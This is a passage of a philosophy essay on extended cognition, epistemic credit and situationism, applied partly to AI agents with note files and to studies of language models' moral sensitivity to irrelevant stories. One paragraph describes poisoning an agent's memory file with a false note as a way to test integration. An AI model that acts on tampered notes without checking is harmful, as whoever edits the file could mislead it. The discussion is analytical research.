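The embedded and extended views are closer about credit than about knowledge. On both, Otto gets to the museum because he wrote down the right address and looked it up at the right moment. Rupert can credit him with a competence for keeping and using notes, much as Morris had a competence for finding things out by asking. But the views disagree about whether the notebook's reliability is Otto's own. If a thief takes the notebook, Otto loses a tool on the embedded view and part of his memory on the extended view.

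### Feedback as the boundary

In *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, Palermos (2011) gives a more definite account of when coupling is enough. His example is Travis, a blind man who has spent five years using a device that turns images from a camera on his sunglasses into patterns of stimulation on his tongue. The patterns change as he moves his head, and from these changes he can tell where a chair is, walk to it and sit down. Palermos thinks Travis knows the chair is there. He counts the device as part of the ability through which Travis knows this, because Travis and the device continuously affect each other. Travis's movements change what the camera picks up, which changes how he moves.

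Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, makes this more exact. Let x be the state of Travis's brain and body, and y the state of the device. Each changes according to its own rule:

dx/dt = F(x; y)

dy/dt = G(y; x)

The letter after each semicolon is a parameter, a quantity that the rule takes from outside. The device's state sets a parameter in the rule for Travis, and his state sets one in the rule for the device. An ordinary wall thermometer's reading, by contrast, affects the person who looks at it, but she has almost no effect on the reading. We could work out the thermometer's whole history without mentioning her, and then use it to work out what she does. With Travis and his device, we have to solve both rules together, as we would for the parts of a single system.

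Suppose a chair is 40 degrees to Travis's right. The device shows how far the chair is from the direction he is facing, and at each step he turns by half the angle it shows. He turns to 20 degrees, then 30, then 35, while the displayed angle falls from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5. He ends up facing the chair. Now suppose the device freezes and keeps showing 40. He turns to 20 degrees, then 40, then 60, and goes past the chair. Travis follows the same rule both times, so his accuracy depends on the whole loop, in which each turn changes the displayed angle and that angle determines his next turn.

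One could object that Travis's training deserves the credit and the device only assists him. Palermos replies that an untrained person with a working device would eventually learn to form true beliefs, but a trained person with a faulty device would form them only by luck. The comparison is uneven, because the beginner gets time to learn but the expert gets no time to repair the device. Still, it shows that the device does for Travis what eyes do for most people, and nobody thinks a sighted person should share the credit for seeing with her eyes.

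Palermos also argues that if we need a larger system to describe how two things behave together, we should accept that cognition extends across it, but this does not follow. Ecologists need joint rules to describe foxes and rabbits, because the number of each affects the growth of the other, but the larger system has no mind and the rabbits are not part of the fox population. Mutual feedback can show that two things form one system, but we need a further argument to show that the system is cognitive or that it belongs to one of the two. Travis is a good case because the loop gives him something like perception. A conversation is a harder case, because two people talking continuously affect each other and neither seems to be part of the other's mind. Palermos could say that they form a third system, which would fit McMyler's idea of an ability that speaker and hearer share.

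Requiring feedback also sets a different boundary from Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Pencil and paper are part of the system during a multiplication, since each figure on the page affects the next step, but Telo's phone book is not, because it stays the same whatever he does. Otto's notebook might qualify while he is writing in it, but hardly while it sits in his pocket. Palermos can accept this, because he thinks the case for extended cognition does not need extended beliefs.

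### The inspector and her scanner

Vaesen thinks tools are a problem for credit theories of knowledge whether or not the tools are parts of the mind. He assumes only that people depend on tools to find things out. He imagines a bad archer, Franz, who presses a button to fire a bow that a better archer has already aimed. The arrow hits the target, but that is not Franz's doing. Vaesen argues that a person can come to know something in much the same way, without the success being their own doing.

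Vaesen's main example is Sissi, a baggage inspector who finds a bomb with a new scanner that keeps her alert. He chose the details to avoid two replies that would work for an ordinary thermometer. A thermometer's owner decided to use it and learned to trust it, and without it she would have no belief about the temperature instead of a false one. Sissi's supervisor, Joseph, chose her scanner, and she would have trusted him just as much about the old one. With the old scanner, she would have falsely believed that the bag was harmless. Since her faculties are the same in both cases, Vaesen concludes that the machine makes the difference between her being right and being wrong. She knows about the bomb even though her abilities are not the most salient part of the explanation, as Greco's account required them to be.

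A defender could say that Sissi and Joseph share the credit. Vaesen answers, much as Lackey did about Morris, that a credit requirement loose enough to count Sissi as knowing would also count Gettier cases as knowledge, such as an inspector who mistakes a hairdryer for a bomb when a real bomb lies behind it. He would therefore keep the claim that knowledge always involves some credit, but stop using credit to define knowledge.

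Kelp replies that the puzzle does not depend on the scanner, since the credit would shift with the conversation in the same way if the airport gave its inspectors a drug that kept them vigilant. The difficulty comes from salience, so credit theories already faced it. Kelp thinks Greco can deal with it by saying that people call someone a knower to mark her as a good source of information. For that purpose, it matters how well Sissi works with the scanner, not who installed it. Sosa's simpler answer is that, with the new scanner, Sissi has a disposition to form true beliefs about bombs and manifests it when she finds this one.

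Kelp is right, and Sosa's three parts of competence show more exactly why. Alertness is part of Sissi's shape, meaning her condition at the time. The scanner improves her shape, as the drug or a good night's sleep would, and she then finds the bomb by looking. The new scanners made inspectors more attentive, though Vaesen denies that greater attentiveness alone could explain their better results. Explaining why inspectors do better than they used to is also different from explaining why Sissi found this bomb. Franz's case differs from hers because his equipment does the aiming. A scanner that drew a red circle around every bomb would be more like Franz's bow, and an inspector who only reported the circles could claim little credit for finding the bombs.

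Vaesen accepts that his argument would fail if the scanner were part of an extended Sissi, since her extended faculties would then explain her success. Wheeler concludes that the example shows at most that someone can know without credit when her cognition is embedded. He also doubts that we can learn much from it about ordinary tools. Sissi's abilities stay the same when the scanner changes, and she would probably have failed with the old one. By contrast, someone who looks up a fact on her phone uses abilities she might have used to find it in a book, and people's brains often adapt to the tools they use.

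### Clark's dilemma

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, finds a difficulty for people who accept both extended minds and virtue epistemology. It seems that Otto can't be both an extended thinker and a knower. Pritchard had argued that Otto fits the two views well. In Pritchard's version, Otto realises that his memory is fading, decides to use a notebook, and takes care to keep it within reach, all of which is to his credit. Clark says that he and Chalmers deliberately left this out. People do not usually decide to rely on their memories or monitor them. The more attention Otto pays to the notebook, the more it looks like equipment rather than memory. But if he never thinks about the notebook, it's hard to see what skill he is using.

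Pritchard had already weakened one side of this dilemma. He allows that children know things through their senses without any idea why their senses are reliable. He also allows that a person can integrate even a new device if they would respond to conflicts between it and their other sources. Clark also mentions Adams's example of patients with replacement lenses for cataracts, who can trust what they see from the first day without knowing anything about the lenses. In later work, Palermos requires only that a person be able to notice when something is going wrong, but Clark thinks this still requires too much awareness.

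Clark's own answer draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. If you look at the back of a hollow mask from a modest distance, you see a face that sticks out, because your brain expects faces to stick out. Always seeing what you expect would be dangerous, so the brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is at the moment and weights it accordingly, for example by giving vision less weight in fog. On this theory, the brain does this checking constantly, without the person's knowledge.

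Clark imagines a version of Temp whose helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp never consciously notices the pattern, but her brain learns it, so she doesn't attend to the thermometer on Wednesdays. If the helper's day off moved to Tuesday, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark thinks this unconscious care is a real cognitive virtue. Otto's brain could treat his notebook the same way, relying on it as long as it proves accurate.

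This account explains well how someone can deserve credit without thinking about her tools, and it fits the idea that integration is responsiveness to correction. It does not depend much on predictive processing, since any unconscious mechanism that learns from errors would do. But the example gives Clark less support than he needs, because on the other days the helper still does the matching, as he did for Temp.

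Unconscious checking also does not show which tools are parts of a mind. A brain can learn how far to trust a colleague or a weather forecast in the same way, and neither becomes part of anyone's memory. Clark separates the notebook from the thermometer by returning to the original conditions, that Otto always has the notebook and consults it automatically.

It may be easier to deny that attention makes a tool external. Clark says only that a notebook looks like equipment while Otto examines it, and that such care works "temporarily" against its being part of him. A woman who doubts her memory may go back to check that she locked the door, but this does not make her memory external. She may also choose her glasses with great care and then forget about them for years. Otto could likewise show skill in setting up his notebook and then take it for granted. In a variant that Pritchard discusses,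 Otto's wife sets up the notebook and helps keep it working. Much of the care is then hers, and Otto's claim to credit for the notebook's reliability depends more on whether he would notice if it became unreliable.

### Ownership

Wheeler's account implies that the care was never necessary. He thinks credit depends on whether a person owns the resource she uses, and that owning it requires only the right kind of functional integration. His example is Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman whom Seneca mocked for his bad memory. Sabinus bought slaves, had them memorise poetry, and placed them at the end of his couch during dinner parties to supply him with verses. He believed that he knew whatever his slaves knew. According to Wheeler, Sabinus was right that credit depends on ownership but wrong to think that legal property was the relevant kind. The slaves would also have had a better claim to the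 credit, since they had learned the poems and could recite them without him.

Wheeler takes the idea of integration from Rupert, who thinks a mental state belongs to someone if it is a state of a mechanism in her cognitive architecture. This architecture is the fairly stable set of mechanisms she uses across tasks, and Rupert measures how much they depend on each other. By his measure, everything cognitive is inside the body. Wheeler thinks Rupert gives too much weight to persistence and that a temporary combination of brain and tool can also be integrated. But Wheeler does not say exactly what the right kind of integration is, which is the hardest part of the problem.

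In an example of Aizawa's, a student named Otis skips his organic chemistry classes, copies the textbook onto small cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor challenges him, he cites Clark and Chalmers and claims that the cards were part of his memory, so he knew the material all along. She fails him because the exam was meant to test other abilities. Wheeler replies that Otis has not relied on the cards for long enough, and that he might have grounds for an appeal if he had. The tutor's argument is stronger if she wanted to know what Otis could do without the cards. His A could be his own achievement in looking things up without showing that he had learned any chemistry.

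### Integration by degrees

Carter and Kallestrup think it is a mistake to look for one set of necessary and sufficient conditions. They reject the natural idea that a tool is part of someone's thinking if and only if it is part of an ability that can give her knowledge. Their counterexample is the Memoraid, a chip that doctors implant in a man with Alzheimer's disease while he sleeps, and that his family never tells him about. It stores and retrieves what he learns, and feels to him exactly like his own memory. Carter and Kallestrup hold that the chip is part of his thinking, since it does at least as much as Otto's notebook does. But they deny that it gives him knowledge, because he resembles Truetemp, who had no idea that his temperature beliefs came from an implant.

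They therefore add further conditions to Clark's three and to past endorsement. In some cases the person should accept that the device exists and plays a role in her thinking, and when the question is whether she knows something, she should also accept that the device is reliable. A tool does not have to meet every condition, but the more it meets, the more integrated it is. Some conditions count for more than others in particular cases.

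We can illustrate this with the first four conditions: availability with regular use, trust, easy access and past endorsement. Otto meets all four. Carter and Kallestrup also describe a man who seldom needs his notebook and so meets all but regular use. Telo meets all but past endorsement if he carries his phone book everywhere and trusts it. If the conditions count equally, these two men tie at three points each, although the notebook seems much more like a memory than the phone book does. If past endorsement counts for three points and the others for one each, Otto scores six, the man with the little-used notebook five, and Telo three. Carter and Kallestrup do not give numbers, but they give past endorsement extra weight for memory.

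The cluster account explains why people feel less sure about some tools than about others. Its weakness is that its verdicts depend mostly on the weights, and the only obvious way to set the weights is to look at the verdicts we want. The account also still needs thresholds. Carter and Kallestrup say a device may have to be sufficiently integrated before it can give someone beliefs or knowledge, so we still need to know how much integration is enough.

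Their verdict about the Memoraid is also doubtful. Truetemp's device gives him beliefs he never acquired for himself, while the Memoraid chip only keeps what its user has learned. If the user would correct a false memory from the chip as readily as one from his brain, it is hard to see why he should have to know the chip exists. Most people know little about where their memories are stored, and someone who thought they were in his heart would still remember his own name.

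### An agent that keeps notes

AI agents that keep notes in files raise the same questions. A coding agent, for example, consists of a language model and a harness. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and its parameters do not change between sessions, so the harness lets it write notes and read them later. If the agent discovers on Monday that a program's tests fail unless a certain server is running, it can write this down, then read the note on Tuesday and start the server so that the tests pass.

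The file largely meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions if the harness loads it at the start of every session and the model acts on it without hesitation. The agent also endorsed the note when writing it, in whatever sense it can endorse anything. The file may even have a better claim than Otto's notebook to being part of the system, because the model retains nothing else from Monday, whereas Otto remembers some things without his notebook. A folder of manuals that the agent has never opened is more like Telo's phone book.

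Adams and Aizawa's point about derived content is less useful here. The words in the file have only derived content, but on Keshet's view so does everything a language model produces. Anyone who agrees with him cannot use derived content to include the model in the system but exclude the file. On Rupert's account, it would matter which parts stay together. A model that works with the same file for months forms a stable arrangement with it, which might count as an architecture if the two also depend on each other in the way he requires. If engineers supply a new file for every job and often change the model, the files look more like part of the setting.

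Whether the file meets Palermos's criterion depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent keeps a plan there, revises it after every step, and rereads it before the next one, the agent and the file affect each other throughout the task. Instructions that the agent can read but not change don't meet the criterion, however much they influence the agent, because the agent doesn't affect them. A strict reading of "continuous" feedback would exclude even the revised plan, since the agent and the file take turns, but it would also exclude multiplying on paper for the same reason.

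Clark's dilemma applies to the agent too. If the agent accepts every note without checking, the file works more like memory, but anyone who can edit the file can mislead it. Researchers could test how well the agent and file are integrated by planting a false note, for example that the tests need a server that no longer exists. A well-integrated agent would drop the note after a few failures, while a badly integrated one would keep looking for the server. Because the model's parameters are fixed, the agent cannot slowly learn to distrust the file as a person might, and would have to record the failures, perhaps in the same file. An agent that noted where each entry came from and rechecked old ones would come closer to accepting the file's reliability in the way Carter and Kallestrup require.

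The parity principle was meant to show that the skull is not the boundary of the mind, but an AI agent has no skull. The file can be outside the model and still be part of the agent, if the agent includes the harness and what it stores. People should treat the notes as part of the setting when comparing two models, but not when comparing two complete agents. Wheeler's remark about Sabinus also applies to a company that owns the file. Owning it does not earn the company credit for the agent's successes, though its engineers may deserve some for the harness, as Joseph does for the scanner.

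Even if the file is part of the agent, not everything in it is the agent's own discovery. The note about the server records something the agent worked out on Monday, so the agent's success on Tuesday depends on its own earlier work. If an engineer had written that note in the file, the agent would have started the server just as reliably, but it would have been more like Morris, who found the tower because someone told him where it was.

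## Does a virtue that depends on its surroundings belong to the agent?

Notebooks and colleagues can help people find things out more reliably, and other people can help them behave better. A man may be honest for years partly because his friends expect it of him and would notice if he lied. Most people would call the honesty his own. But if he would start lying among different friends, perhaps the friends he has now deserve some of the credit.

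Gilbert Harman, in 1999, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), raised a broader doubt about whether many people have virtues at all. They were criticising a modern view derived from Aristotle. Alfano and Skorburg, in *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, describe a virtue on this view as an admirable trait that people acquire through habit and show consistently in different situations. The modern version adds that almost everyone could become virtuous if they started early enough. Situationists such as Harman and Doris reply that small features of a situation, such as a smell or a noise, explain behaviour at least as well as traits do. A lack of effort would not explain why virtue is so scarce, because parents try hard to bring up good children and most adults want to be good.

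### A dime, a late start and a scientist's orders

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin-return slots of some public telephones. As each caller walked away, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick them up, but only 1 of the other 25 did. Situationists often cite this result because a dime seems far too small to determine whether someone is kind. However, Blevins and Murphy (1974) repeated the experiment and found no relationship between finding a dime and helping, and Weyant and Clark (1977) also failed to reproduce the effect.

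Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those just on time and 10 per cent of those running late. Some of the students who hurried past were on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan. The groups had only about 13 students each, so the percentages are rough. In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues, hurrying mattered mainly when participants thought the experimenter was relying on them. Some of the seminarians may therefore have felt torn between helping the man and not letting the experimenter down.

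Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment has held up better. In 1963 he reported that 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving another man what they believed were electric shocks, up to 450 volts. Burger (2009) ran a version that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70 per cent of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in a similar study of Milgram's.

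The situationist argument needs large effects from morally unimportant features of a situation, and these experiments do not clearly provide them. Milgram's effect is large, and other researchers have found something similar, but a scientist insisting that someone continue is not a small feature of a situation. Finding a dime is trivial, but its effect has not replicated.

These experiments also tested each person only once, so they cannot show whether one person would behave consistently across situations. Funder and Ozer (1983) expressed several famous situational effects, including those of hurry and obedience, as correlations, and most were about 0.4. Critics had argued that character traits were unimportant because their correlations with behaviour were rarely higher than that. By this measure, situations have a strong effect on behaviour, but not clearly a stronger one than traits.

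### Rare virtues and narrow ones

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, describe another reply, which accepts the experimental results. Virtue may be a specialised skill that takes long practice, which would explain why few people have it. Few people can play the violin well either, and nobody concludes that musical skill doesn't exist. This reply is compatible with the existence of virtue, but not with the modern assumption that almost everyone can acquire it, and it implies that most good deeds come from something less than virtue.

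Doris allows that people have local traits, which are reliable only in a narrow range of situations. Someone might be honest about money in the office but not about her age at a party. Sosa's account of competence suggests that a trait can be someone's own even if it works only in certain conditions, just as a driver's skill can be her own even though it requires light and a dry road. But not every condition is acceptable. People who drop their papers need help whether or not a passer-by has just found a dime, so a kindness that depends on finding a dime fails at its purpose of helping people who need it.

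People can also choose their situations. Shaw and colleagues mention the situationist advice that a recovering alcoholic should stay away from bars. If he follows it, his sobriety depends on his surroundings, but he chooses them. He resembles Sosa's huntress, Diana, who knows which shots to refuse. He deserves credit for managing his weakness, though that is a different success from resisting a drink in front of him.

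### Intellectual virtues

Mark Alfano extended the challenge to intellectual virtues in 2012. One of his targets was intellectual courage, and Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are a natural test of it. Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. People almost never made mistakes when they judged alone, but in the group about a third of their answers followed the majority. Alfano later argued that situationism also threatens the view that ordinary inference is reliable.

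Virtue reliabilism counts true beliefs as knowledge when they come from the knower's reliable abilities. In *Vicious Minds* (2014), Lauren Olin and Doris argue against this view that trivial changes of context alter how well people think, just as they alter how well people behave. This leaves reliabilists with a trade-off. If a cognitive virtue has to work in a wide range of contexts, few people have any, but if it only has to work in a narrow range, the virtues people have are plentiful but not very impressive.

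Like the dime finding, some of the evidence that trivial things influence thinking has not held up. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that students did better on a short test of tricky sums when it was printed in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled data from more than 7,000 people and found no such advantage.

Even if the evidence were stronger, narrow competences would be enough for credit. Olin and Doris are right that a narrow ability is less admirable than a broad one, but this matters mainly for praise. A person who judges lengths accurately when nobody is pressing her to agree is right because of her eyesight. Asch's experiment shows that she may still lack the courage to contradict a group, but courage is a different ability.

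### Virtue that comes from being expected to have it

Alfano also suggests a more hopeful response to situationism. If people are so sensitive to their surroundings, the right surroundings could make them behave well. In *Character as Moral Fiction* (2013), he describes what he calls factitious, or artificial, virtue. A woman might act generously because she thinks of herself as generous and, more importantly, because she knows her friends expect her to be. Alfano and Skorburg explain that, on this view, the virtue belongs to a whole made up of the woman and her social and physical surroundings.

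A well-known experiment shows how this might work. In 1975 Miller, Brickman and Bolen reported that pupils whose teacher told them they were tidy dropped less litter than pupils whose teacher told them they ought to be tidy. Each condition had only one class, so part of the difference may have come from the classes themselves. Still, most people know the feeling of not wanting to disappoint someone who thinks well of them.

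A factitious virtue begins with a statement that may be false. When the teacher tells the pupils they are tidy, they become tidier, which makes her statement true. This is a little like the helper warming the room to match Temp's thermometer, but here the pupils themselves change to match the statement. Their tidiness can therefore belong to them, whereas the room's temperature was never Temp's doing.

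Whether generous acts of this kind manifest generosity depends on how the expectations work. Suppose a woman gives money to a neighbour only because her friends are watching and she would be embarrassed not to. Her friends' expectations explain the gift, but it manifests her fear of embarrassment rather than generosity. Suppose instead that being thought generous has led her to notice when people need money, and she now gives because they need it. The expectations still help explain the gift, but by helping her respond to the right thing, her neighbour's need. She would probably keep giving for some time after her friends moved away.

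### Embedded or extended?

Alfano and Skorburg think Alfano's earlier account was too quick to treat influences on a virtue as parts of it. They therefore separate two hypotheses. Character is embedded if it depends heavily on things outside the person, and extended if some of those things are literally parts of it. To tell them apart, they adapt the feedback criterion Palermos used for Travis and his tongue device, and add that the influence must be roughly equal in both directions.

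Twitter, for example, affected Justin Bieber far more than he affected Twitter, even though his 52 million followers made up about 7 per cent of all users when the paper was written. Alfano and Skorburg hold that unequal mutual influence like this, or influence in only one direction, can support only embedding.

Alfano and Skorburg's example of balanced influence is a parasite that destroys most of a fish's tongue and attaches itself to the stump. The fish then uses the parasite to hold its prey, while the parasite feeds on the fish. Each depends on the other from moment to moment, and Alfano and Skorburg find it plausible that the parasite has become the fish's tongue.

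### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat, their example of embedded intellectual character, is the worry that doing badly will seem to confirm a negative stereotype about one's group. This worry is supposed to make people do worse. In experiments by Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson (1995), black and white students answered difficult verbal questions from an American graduate admissions exam. Black students did worse than white students when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability, but about as well when they described it as a problem-solving task. These results were adjusted for the students' earlier scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam. In another experiment, black students did worse if they filled in a questionnaire about their background before the test instead of afterwards.

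Alfano and Skorburg describe this as a feedback loop. The stereotype makes the student anxious, anxiety lowers his score, and people take the low score as support for the stereotype. But one student's score barely affects what a whole society believes, so the loop is unbalanced and his character is only embedded. They suggest the influence might be more equal in a class of 15 where the three black pupils regularly did as well as the others.

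Alfano and Skorburg treat stereotype threat as well established, citing a 2008 review by Nguyen and Ryan that put the average effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation. But later studies give it less support. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) set out their methods and analysis in advance, tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and found that reminders about gender did not lower girls' mathematics scores. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) reviewed the earlier experiments and found an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations in those most like real exams, and a smaller one after allowing for unpublished results. The Dutch study concerned gender and mathematics, so it does not directly contradict Steele and Aronson, but the evidence as a whole makes a large effect on ordinary exams unlikely.

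If anxiety costs a student only a few points, and those points barely affect the stereotype, the loop is too weak to show that his character depends heavily on his surroundings. Embedded character could still exist, but Alfano and Skorburg would need a different example to show it.

The example would have been awkward even if the effect were large. A student distracted by worry during a test is like Sosa's archer when she is ill. He still has his skill but is in poor shape to use it. Alfano and Skorburg define the trait as a disposition to perform in certain ways on exams, which does depend on how threatening the exam feels. But people who admire someone's intellectual character usually admire his ability to think rather than his exam results on a bad day.

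### Ashley and Azim

Their example of extended moral character is the friendship between Ashley and Azim, who see each other three or four days a week. Each wants the other to be a good person and to think well of them, and both know this. If Azim starts to behave badly, Ashley tells him, and she tells him again if he continues. He has also learned to imagine what she would say, and he revises his expectations when she surprises him. She does the same with him. They also expand each other's sense of what they can do, since Ashley may attempt something difficult only because Azim is confident that she can manage it.

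Alfano and Skorburg argue that each friend's character depends on the other's in a continuous and balanced way, so their characters are extended. The friendship also makes their good conduct more secure. Suppose that Azim, on his own, would lie on 20 of every 100 occasions when lying would benefit him. If imagining his friend Ashley's reaction prevents half of those lies, and a word from her prevents half of the rest, he will lie on only 5.

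The description seems true of many good friendships, but the argument has a gap, because balanced influence does not seem to make one thing part of another. If it made the parasite part of the fish, it would also make the fish part of the parasite, and two things cannot each be part of the other. If the parasite counts as a tongue, that is because it holds the fish's prey as a tongue would. A metal tongue that did the same job would qualify equally well, even though the fish would have no effect on it.

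Brogaard (2014), in *A Partial Defense of Extended Knowledge*, lets us state the question about Azim more exactly. In one sense of constitution, something helps to constitute a thing only if it is necessarily part of that thing. Ashley does not help to constitute Azim's honesty in this sense if he could have had the same honesty with a different friend. In a weaker sense, she helps to constitute it if, in every situation where she helps to do the job of honesty, she is part of whatever does that job. So we need to know what job honesty does, and whether Ashley does some of it.

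An honest person notices when he is about to deceive someone and stops because it would be deception. When Azim is alone with a client and imagines Ashley's reaction, everything he uses to notice and stop is in his own head. Ashley shaped his conscience, but that does not make Ashley part of it. Brogaard makes a similar point about kittens that grow up with one eye closed and never develop normal sight. A cat's sight depends on what it saw early in life, but those early experiences are not part of what it sees as an adult.

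When Ashley is in the room and stops Azim in the middle of a lie, she does seem to serve some of the function of honesty. But then the honesty is less clearly Azim's, because Ashley was the one who noticed the lie. We could say that the two are honest together, as McMyler says a speaker and a hearer share an ability. That fits the example better than saying Ashley is part of Azim, and it explains why the relationship works equally well in both directions.

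### When the friend leaves

Suppose Ashley moves abroad and loses touch with Azim. If he still imagines her reactions, he will lie on 10 occasions out of 100. If that habit also fades, he will go back to lying on 20. On both views, people would notice the same change in him. As with Otto's stolen notebook, the only disagreement is about whether he has lost a part of himself or a support.

Neither view gives us reason to withdraw praise for what Azim did before Ashley left. An archer's shot can be apt even if a storm nearly reached the range, and Azim's refusal to deceive a client can be honest even if he would have deceived her a year later. He deserves praise for refusing if he did so because he saw that the client would be misled. If he refused only because Ashley would have found out, he was avoiding trouble, and her leaving makes that easier to see.

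Praise for his character in general is different, because it is partly a prediction. Someone who calls Azim honest implies that he can be trusted even when Ashley is not around. If he begins to lie soon after she leaves, we should conclude that the earlier praise was too broad and that "honest among friends" would have been more accurate.

Ashley also deserves some praise for Azim's conduct, and this need not reduce the praise he deserves. He chose a friend who would tell him the truth and he listened to her, which not everyone would do. Alfano and Skorburg leave open whether we are responsible for our friends' characters. If their description of friendship is right, friends have at least some responsibility for each other's characters, including when the influence is bad, since two friends can encourage each other's cruelty through the same kind of feedback.

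### Unpleasant stories and language models

Researchers have recently asked the situationist question about language models. Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 images as distractors, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man with bad breath grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The distractors were all meant to be irrelevant to the moral question that followed.

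In the main experiment, a model read a story, then the word "Later" and a short scenario, and had to choose between two actions. The researchers looked at scenarios in which one action followed a common moral rule and the other broke it. They calculated

p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)),

where each p is the probability the model gave to that answer. If it gave 60 per cent to following the rule and 20 per cent to breaking it, the score would be 60/80, or 75 per cent. They tried both orders of the answers and averaged the results. In the scenarios where one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring him, the scores were as follows.

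| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The most striking result is Llama's drop of about 30 points after unpleasant stories, but its score also fell by about 20 points after neutral ones. The model seems to have had trouble with any long passage before the question, which is more like a child misunderstanding a test than a bad mood. Qwen is a better example of the situationist effect because its score was nearly 13 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. GPT-4.1 lost only about one point, although its small probability of breaking the rule rose roughly sevenfold.

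The effects were less consistent when the models judged other people. After unpleasant stories, Qwen called everyday actions wrong 33 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent without a story. But when it judged longer accounts of real quarrels from an internet forum, it became far less likely to blame the person who wrote the account. Images had much weaker effects than text, and the largest drop was slightly over one point.

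Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some more sensitive to it. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate. The model seems to have been predicting what someone would do after the events in the story, rather than deciding what they should do. Three of the four models were also small, so these results may be weak evidence about the strongest current models.

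### Sensitivity to things that matter

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages and changed details that could matter morally. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others made the victims members of the user's family. The researchers tested 22 models, asking about each version 60 times with different wordings and answer orders.

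Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had strongly favoured the rule shifted about as much as those that were less sure. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction, by 12.2 points when the victims were family, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. In most models, by contrast, explicit benefits produced the largest shift.

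These shifts are not evidence that the models lack character, because a virtuous person would also consider how much good an action does and who depends on her. Someone who ignored such things would be rigid. The drunk man outside the station, by contrast, should not matter, because he has nothing to do with the choice. An agent with a stable moral trait should respond to relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones, so a good test would make both kinds of change to the same dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant changes.

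They did find a source of sensitivity to context inside a model. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity on dilemmas with and without the added details and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average from the model's activity removed the shift towards breaking the rule, and adding more of it made the shift larger. This steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by only 1 to 3 points. At least for Llama-3.1-8B, part of what makes its judgments depend on context belongs to the model.

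### Whose trait is it?

On one reading, these results show that language models have no stable moral traits. Shaw and colleagues think their findings challenge the assumption that models have stable values. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small models to answer varied questions about the same situation while keeping to a single ethical theory. They turned the answers into logical statements and found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of comparisons, although some combinations of theory and situation produced almost none. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, which may explain some of the contradictions.

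On another reading, a moral trait belongs to a model and its context together. Alfano and Skorburg's criterion does not support this for a single question, because the prompt affects the model but the model does not affect the prompt. A long conversation is a better candidate, since the model's answers influence what the user writes next. Even then, the arguments about Ashley and Azim apply, and mutual influence alone would not make the user part of the model's honesty.

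The table above suggests that the first reading is too general. GPT-4.1 and Llama read the same stories and responded very differently, so the difference must lie in the models. GPT-4.1 has at least a fairly stable disposition to follow clear moral rules in short scenarios, while a paragraph about hairdressing can disrupt Llama's. These are local traits like the ones Doris accepts that people have, and researchers have to find their limits separately for each model.

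Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, proposes a harder test. Researchers would disturb a model's internal states for some time, stop, and see whether it returned to appropriate behaviour in new contexts without its original instructions. They would compare it with a second model that had behaved the same way before the disturbance, but only because it was prompted to. If both recovered equally well, the test would not have distinguished a disposition from compliance. Zare adds that recovery is not virtue, since a bad disposition can be just as stable. Nor would recovery be enough for character, which Zare thinks requires something like a body to regulate, a continuous history and a unified sense of self.

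Noller (2026) also denies that stable, rule-guided behaviour amounts to virtue in models trained to follow a written set of principles. Noller argues that virtue requires a body, feelings and practical judgment, and proposes an approach called Extended Morality, which examines how people, technology and institutions together shape moral conduct. Zare describes this as moving virtue into "extended moral ecologies", but it may move only our attention there, because Noller still reserves virtue for embodied agents.

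Shaw and colleagues suggest that developers keep emotional but irrelevant material away from models, for example by cutting a case down to its main facts before asking for a decision. Unlike the recovering alcoholic who avoids bars, the model does not choose its surroundings, so the developers deserve the credit for arranging them. But if the model then chooses well because of the facts that remain, the choice is still due to its own competence.

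## Is competence that rests on environmental correlations the system's own?

A detail that has nothing to do with a task can mislead a learned system or lead it to the right answer. In Berlin in 1904, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, read and do arithmetic. Hans also answered correctly when several other people questioned him, which made a trick seem unlikely.

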